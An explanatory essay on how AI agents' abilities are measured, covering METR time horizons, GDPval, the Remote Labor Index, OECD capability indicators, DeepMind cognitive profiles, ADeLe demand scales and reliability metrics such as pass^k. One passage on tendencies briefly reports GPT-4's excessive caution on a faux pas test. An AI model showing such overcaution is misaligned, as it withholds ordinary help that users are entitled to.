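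Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For a four-hour task, log₂(4 ÷ 4) is 0, so the predicted chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. At an 80% chance, success is four times as likely as failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours, which is 4 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 0.81 hours.

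| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 71 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Real agents have similar curves. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's estimates for GPT-5 of two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a slope of about 0.56.

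A model's chance of success on an individual task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve therefore partly reflects differences between tasks of the same length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against reading it as the risk that an agent goes wrong during a single task.

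### Twelve hours, or anywhere from five to 66

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for them were more often guesses than measurements.

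The interval is so wide because METR has to find the task length at which an agent starts to fail. If the agent solves nearly every task, the curve depends largely on the few it fails, and choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

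Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The gap may be closing, since METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

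The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of four hours could then be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. This error doesn't affect the doubling time because it multiplies all the horizons by the same amount. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

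Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. The paper found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

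METR lists reasons not to read a horizon as the length of job an AI system can take over. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people it times are new to them, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. Someone who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be unusable in a real project.

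### Office tasks and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers far more kinds of work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A model receives a request, often with reference files, and produces something like a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare its work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

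The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, including product designs, animations and video games. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

Both benchmarks appeared in autumn 2025, and both count how often an AI system's work was at least as good as a professional's. Their first results were very different:

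| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Typical work | documents, slides, spreadsheets | designs, videos, games, 3D models |
| Best AI system in 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Manus |
| Work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Part of the difference comes from length, since an average freelance project takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. If a project consisted of four such tasks and an agent had an independent 47.6% chance of doing each one well enough, it would succeed at all four only about 5% of the time. The calculation is crude, but it shows that an agent can match professionals on nearly half of single tasks and still complete hardly any whole projects.

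The kind of work explains much of the remaining difference between the two benchmarks. Language models work best with text and code, which make up much of GDPval. The Remote Labor Index includes animations and architectural models, which require specialised software and the ability to see what is wrong with the result. Neither benchmark is a random sample of the economy. GDPval covers computer work, so its nursing tasks leave out patient care, and the Remote Labor Index covers projects that clients can give to a stranger online.

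These first results are now out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's work matched or beat the professionals' in 83% of GDPval comparisons. Manus's 2.5% result is also a poor guide to what current agents can do with a freelance project.

Graders' taste affects both scores. In GDPval, human graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement is about style, and a grader may prefer a neatly formatted report to a more accurate one. Defenders can reply that real clients have tastes too, and that a professional is more likely than a program to notice when a report doesn't answer the client's question. This reply is convincing for work where presentation matters, but less so for a medical or financial document, where one error the grader misses could outweigh every other quality.

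### Does AI make people faster?

Most people who use AI at work work alongside it, so another approach is to measure how much faster it makes them. In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

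The result applied to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects unusually well. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI, with an error range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Such experiments become harder to run as the tools improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them.

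METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This measures the improvement from one model to the next on a single task, but not how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

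### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

AI developers can also measure how much of their own work agents complete. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, compared with 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex inference code, the software that runs finished models.

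These tasks come from real research, but researchers chose which ones to give to agents. If they keep back work they expect an agent to fail, the success rate overestimates how well agents would do across all research tasks. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that, at 80% success, the horizon implied by METR's trend is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

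Naam is right about the direction of the gap, since OpenAI also found that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the size of the gap is doubtful, because Naam extrapolated the METR horizons from a general index of model ability instead of using METR's measurements. Comparing horizons at 80% success also magnifies the gap. Some real tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam lists, and if 15% of requests were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, about ten times their 80% horizon. In the worked example above, the 50% horizon was five times the 80% one. If METR's curve for current models has a slope similar to the one in that example, the gap at 50% success would be about half the one Naam reports.

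In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also tested six current models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that employs her. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested much longer and less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Because the papers weren't public, an agent couldn't look up the findings or recall them from training.

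Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to graphics processors and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, though the researchers had to repair a bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

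The research itself was much weaker. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, they saw nearly all the same failures.

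The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been biased. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because blind reviewing at conferences is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, especially as the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same criticisms. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only two questions, both at the level of a top conference, so it doesn't show how agents would do on the more routine work that makes up much of AI research. The models it tested are also no longer among the strongest.

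Critics of tests based on real work object that a failed job doesn't show which ability was missing. Kirgis and colleagues could partly answer this because they read the agents' full records, which ruled out weak engineering as the cause. But they disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become locked into an early idea. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. This might mean that the model could recognise bad research but not improve it. It might also mean that the reviewer would have rejected any paper, which Kirgis and colleagues couldn't check because neither agent produced a good one.

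## The case for combining the abilities in one rating or profile

Tests of separate abilities produce scores that are hard to compare. A model may complete 46% of a set of travel plans and score 92 on a word test, but those numbers don't show whether it is better at planning or at creativity. Some researchers want to report the abilities together on a common scale, mainly for people who make decisions about schools, jobs and regulation.

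The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes this case in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Benchmark results mean little to outsiders, and even AI researchers can't tell how they relate to real tasks. Listing what AI can do task by task doesn't help much, because an economy has thousands of different work tasks. Those tasks draw on far fewer basic capabilities, so a policymaker could follow progress in all of them. The OECD also runs PISA, which compares the skills of 15-year-olds across countries, and in *From PISA to AI* it sets out the long-term aim of "a PISA for AI".

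### Five levels, assigned by experts

The OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators cover nine human abilities, including social interaction, problem solving and creativity, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Ideally, the ratings would come from tests that both people and AI systems take. Such tests don't exist for many of the abilities, so the group used the benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems they could find, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The OECD says the gaps were large for social interaction and creativity.

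The ratings describe the most advanced systems of November 2024. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the reasons for them:

| Scale | Rating | Systems behind the rating | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; Sony's robot dog AIBO | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Programs for narrow problems such as logistics planning | Meet some requirements of level 3, but too unreliable |
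| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program | Typically 2 |

A rating can hide large differences between systems. GPT-4o and the robot dog are rated at the same level in social interaction, but GPT-4o reached it through a strong memory for social information, while the dog has a body and basic perception but solves only simple problems. The 3 for creativity is based on a program that found surprising strategies in games, so anyone who takes it as a rating of chatbots will overestimate how creative the experts judged chatbots to be.

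The cut-offs between levels are also loose, because a system can reach a level by reliably showing "most aspects" of that level's description. Language models only just reached level 3 in language. They met most of the description despite weak analytical reasoning, invented facts and an inability to learn as they go. A rule that required every aspect would have put them at level 2.

A more serious problem for a common scale is that the levels aren't equivalent across abilities. On the knowledge scale, AI stops inventing facts only at level 5, but on the scale for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), it can evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD says future versions may need to harmonise the levels. Until they do, a 3 for creativity and a 2 for social interaction don't show that AI is more creative than it is socially able.

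All nine ratings were 2 or 3, largely because of how the experts built the scales. They used the lower levels for what AI had already achieved and the upper levels for what remained, so the best systems of the time had to score near the middle. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI was about halfway to human ability. The level descriptions are more useful than the numbers because they define in advance what would count as progress.

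The ratings quickly became outdated. The experts judged early reasoning models such as o1-preview too unreliable for level 3 in problem solving, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has since outscored the classical planners it was compared with. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

### From ratings to jobs

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the indicators to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI. It compares the levels an occupation requires on the nine scales with the levels AI has reached, and combines the differences in an AI Capability Gap index. For example, if a job requires level 4 in social interaction and AI is at level 2, AI falls two levels short on that scale. An occupation with a small total gap is highly exposed.

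According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the analysis covers about 900 occupations. Office and administrative work has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, and bookkeepers and data entry clerks score at or near zero. Community and social service work has the largest gap, at 6.4, followed by legal work and teaching at 5.8.

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* stresses that the index doesn't predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices. A gap of zero means only that the ratings match the job's requirements, not that an agent could keep a firm's books. In τ³-bench's simulated bank, the top-ranked agent solves only about half of the tasks.

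The ratings are also based on the best systems in each field, so different systems can meet different requirements of the same job. If the index uses the creativity rating of 3, a game-playing program may supply the creativity for a job while a chatbot supplies the language, although no employer can buy the two as one system.

Small changes in the ratings can greatly change which jobs count as highly exposed to AI. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management. The cut-offs between levels are loose enough that experts could reasonably disagree by one level. A government that uses the index to plan retraining should therefore check how its conclusions change when each rating moves up or down by one level.

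### A position among people

Measuring AI against people would avoid some of this guesswork. *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first published in 2023, ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they match. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for a single kind of task, and a general one. The OECD objects that a standard such as outperforming 100% of people is abstract and hard to measure.

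In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a Google DeepMind framework intended to make such comparisons measurable. It divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Planning belongs to the faculty called executive functions, which also includes suppressing impulses and switching between ways of thinking. Tool use is part of generation, the faculty of producing speech, text and actions. Creativity isn't one of the ten, but executive functions also include the ability to produce many distinct ideas.

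The evaluation would work like this:

1. The AI system takes a range of tests for each faculty, in several formats and at several levels of difficulty. The questions stay private, and an independent party checks both the tests and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tests under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

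A system that outperforms 620 of 1,000 people on the tests of executive functions is at the 62nd percentile for that faculty. Its percentiles for the ten faculties make up its cognitive profile, so no one has to decide how much planning is worth compared with memory.

Burnell and colleagues argue that a system should keep its built-in tools during the tests, because developers often don't disclose how it works inside and its parts may be impossible to separate. But tools can change what a test measures. A system that looks up a historical date on the internet shows that it can search, not that it remembers. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well both can search.

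Percentiles make levels comparable across faculties, since the 62nd percentile has the same meaning for each one. But they work badly on tests that most people find easy. If 90 of 100 people answer every question about false beliefs correctly, a single mistake puts a system behind all 90. Percentiles also don't show any further improvement once a system outperforms the whole sample.

The proposed cut-offs are also stricter than they look. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would fail this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the chance of being above the median on all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but probably still well under half. A system above all ten medians outperforms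 half of the sample on each faculty, but not the same half each time, so it doesn't match half of the sample overall.

The choice of sample matters as much as the cut-off. The 50th percentile of adults who finished secondary school is a much lower standard for writing legal briefs than the 50th percentile of lawyers. But people's abilities change slowly, so a standard based on human performance goes out of date more slowly than one based on what AI can currently do. The tests would still need replacing when questions leak, and each new set of questions would need a new human sample.

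So far, the framework is more of a plan than a measurement. Its published profiles describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them.

### One percentage for general intelligence

A single number is easier to quote than a profile. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offered one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten components from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential map of human mental abilities:

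- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them
- vision, hearing and speed

Each component is worth up to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Equal weights reward breadth, but the total score also depends on how the list divides up the mind. Three of the ten components are memory abilities, while planning and theory of mind are both parts of a single component, on-the-spot reasoning. A system that could neither plan nor work out what others believe could therefore score over 90%. GPT-5 earned only 8 of the 30 points for memory. If memory counted as one component, scored as the average of the three, GPT-5's total would rise to about 65%.

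The ten separate scores are more informative than their sum, which can also hide a crippling weakness. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with the same zero could reach 90% overall and still be severely impaired, like a person with amnesia.

Burnell and colleagues say that this proposal, like other earlier efforts, doesn't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lacks robust comparisons with human performance. The second criticism matters more for the overall score, because without test results from a described group of well-educated adults, 100% is the proposers' estimate of what such an adult can do.

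### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions as well as systems. Their method, ADeLe, scores each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and a written rubric explains each level with examples. The Sally–Anne story, for instance, might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

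Rating questions by hand would take too long, so GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. As a check, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a joint rating for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

To measure an ability, the researchers plot how often a system succeeds at each level of demand and fit a falling curve. The ability score is the level at which the system succeeds half the time, much like METR's time horizon. For each level, they leave out questions that demand a higher level of any other ability, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause.

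Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the model's success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how such scores explain a failure with a system that has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question that demands (0, 4, 1, 0):

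| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System has | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question demands | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low and strength elsewhere can't make up for it. Averages would wrongly predict success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is only 1.25. This is a good argument for profiles over totals. It also shows that either a system with a stronger second ability or an easier version of the question would help.

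### What the benchmarks demand

The same ratings show whether a benchmark measures what its makers intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on nearly every other ability. TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish well between systems. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding. Researchers who disagree about whether models can reason may therefore just be using tests of different difficulty.

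ADeLe covers little of planning, creativity or tool use, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists no scale for any of them. It lists one for understanding other minds, but only about 300 of the 16,108 questions bear on it. Reasoning models did better than others on those questions, though Zhou and colleagues advise interpreting this result with caution. Some of the questions may also demand as much logic as social understanding, so the higher score could partly reflect better logic.

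The four schemes treat the abilities very differently:

| | OECD | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | within problem solving | within executive functions | within on-the-spot reasoning | no scale |
| Social reasoning | own scale | own faculty | within on-the-spot reasoning | own scale |
| Creativity | own scale | only the flow of ideas | only the flow of ideas | no scale |
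| Tool use | no scale | within generation | not scored | no scale |

In most of these schemes, only social reasoning has its own category. Someone choosing an agent to book business trips would learn little from any of them about planning and tool use, the two abilities that matter most for that task.

### Predicting success on new questions

ADeLe's one clear advantage over the other schemes is that its makers tested its predictions. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's 18 demands and how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this program with one that used word embeddings and with a language model they had trained on the full text of the questions.

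The table shows how well each method distinguished successes from failures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
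|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predicted success no better than the trained language model did on familiar tasks, but they predicted it better on new benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average error on new benchmarks of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

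The method was less successful with OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, scoring 0.71 on new benchmarks compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 often succeeded even at level 5. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so their performance would probably be even harder to predict with the same questions. The scales have no upper limit, and the researchers propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, but it will be useful only with questions that hard.

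Microsoft says the predictions are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be right about 71% of the time. The preprint also reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy, so Microsoft's 88% may be a loose description of that figure.

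Having GPT-4o rate the questions and then testing it on them risks circularity. It might rate a question as demanding because the question is hard for GPT-4o in particular, which would make its own failures easier to predict. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, but this was also true for the two methods that didn't use its ratings, so circularity is unlikely to be the main reason.

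### Tendencies as well as abilities

A system can also fail at something it is able to do. GPT-4's excessive caution on the faux pas test, for example, would show up in an ability score as weak social reasoning.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measure such tendencies separately in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More ability never makes a system do worse, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a system has to choose between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, a reckless one gambles on the $500, and one in between makes the best choice, the 50% chance of $30.

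The researchers therefore replace the usual curve, on which success only rises with ability, with one that rises and then falls:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If no amount of the tendency is too much, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the usual curve for an ability.

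Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether models' tendencies help predict their behaviour and success. They pushed six families of models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with abilities predicted success better than either did alone. This suggests that even a complete profile of abilities would leave some failures unexplained. The results don't show how much tendencies matter in ordinary use, because the researchers induced the tendencies and wrote easy questions to bring them out.

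## Whether repeating a test gives the same result

An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Some researchers treat this variation as measurement error and would use the average over repeated tests as the measure of ability. Others hold that consistency is part of the ability, especially for agents whose actions are hard to undo.

An agent's average success rate is often enough to judge it by. If an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 95% of them right, it makes about 500 mistakes, whether the mistakes are random or all involve group bookings. If each mistake is cheap to fix, that total is most of what the airline needs to know. Even Yao and colleagues, who introduced a stricter measure with τ-bench, mainly compare agents by average success.

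But the pattern of mistakes affects what the airline can do about them. If the agent always fails on group bookings, the airline can send those to a person, but if it fails at random, someone has to check everything. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, none of which an average score provides. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* is stricter, counting a workflow that fails one time in five as an incident.

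### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two measures capture these different needs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

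Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or about 0.21. With only two failures, every choice of four includes a success, so pass@4 is 1.

pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on ten attempts and keep one that works. pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and the next customer with the same request expects the same treatment.

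Pass@4 and pass^4 can rank agents in opposite orders. For example, a steady agent might solve the same three-quarters of tasks on every attempt and always fail the rest, while an erratic agent has a 75% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 75%. The steady agent scores 0.75 on both measures, but the erratic agent scores 0.996 on pass@4 (1 − 0.25⁴) and only 0.32 on pass^4 (0.75⁴).

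Real agents fall between these extremes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. They tested three open models with two harnesses and repeated each test ten times. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks with one of the harnesses, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its result on each task had never varied, all three figures would have been the same. With a 34.4% chance of success on every task, it would have had a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%.

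It is therefore a mistake to estimate pass^k by raising the average score to the power *k*. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that this method assumes attempts are independent. For a whole benchmark, it also assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the agent. In practice, an agent may fail some tasks on every attempt. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 and pass@3, so for each task it either succeeded on all three attempts or failed all three. In another category, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

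### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- consistency: whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same
- robustness: whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests
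- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does

They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the metric for outcomes is:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

For the steady agent, *p* is always 1 or 0, so its outcome consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.75 on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.5², or 0.25. These values assume many attempts. With five attempts per task, the erratic agent's measured consistency would average 0.40, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

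Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 165 questions of GAIA's validation set and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Under their protocol, each agent attempts each task five times. They also reworded the requests, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was.

They conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy. The table shows three of the τ-bench results, from Princeton's page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

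| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Progress was slower on GAIA, whose open-ended questions give agents more ways to go wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable there than their predecessors. It also corrects an error in the first preprint, whose formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, quotes that preprint's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which is therefore too low. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents range from 55% to 87%.

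The consistency scores are flat partly because the formula scores an agent that always fails as highly as one that always succeeds. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both score 0.84 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, also had little room to rise, since Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 on τ-bench.

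The τ-bench scores in the table fit three attempts per task rather than five. If so, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five, so the rise in consistency between the two GPT models reflects a difference of one task. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately count failing a task on every attempt as consistent, to keep reliability separate from accuracy. An airline choosing an agent would learn more from pass^k, which credits only tasks solved on every attempt. The number of such tasks rose from at most three for Claude 3 Haiku to at least 18 for GPT-5.5.

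The results for predictability are more worrying. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they have mostly not improved at identifying which tasks they got wrong. An erratic agent would be much easier to use if it could flag its failures for a person to check.

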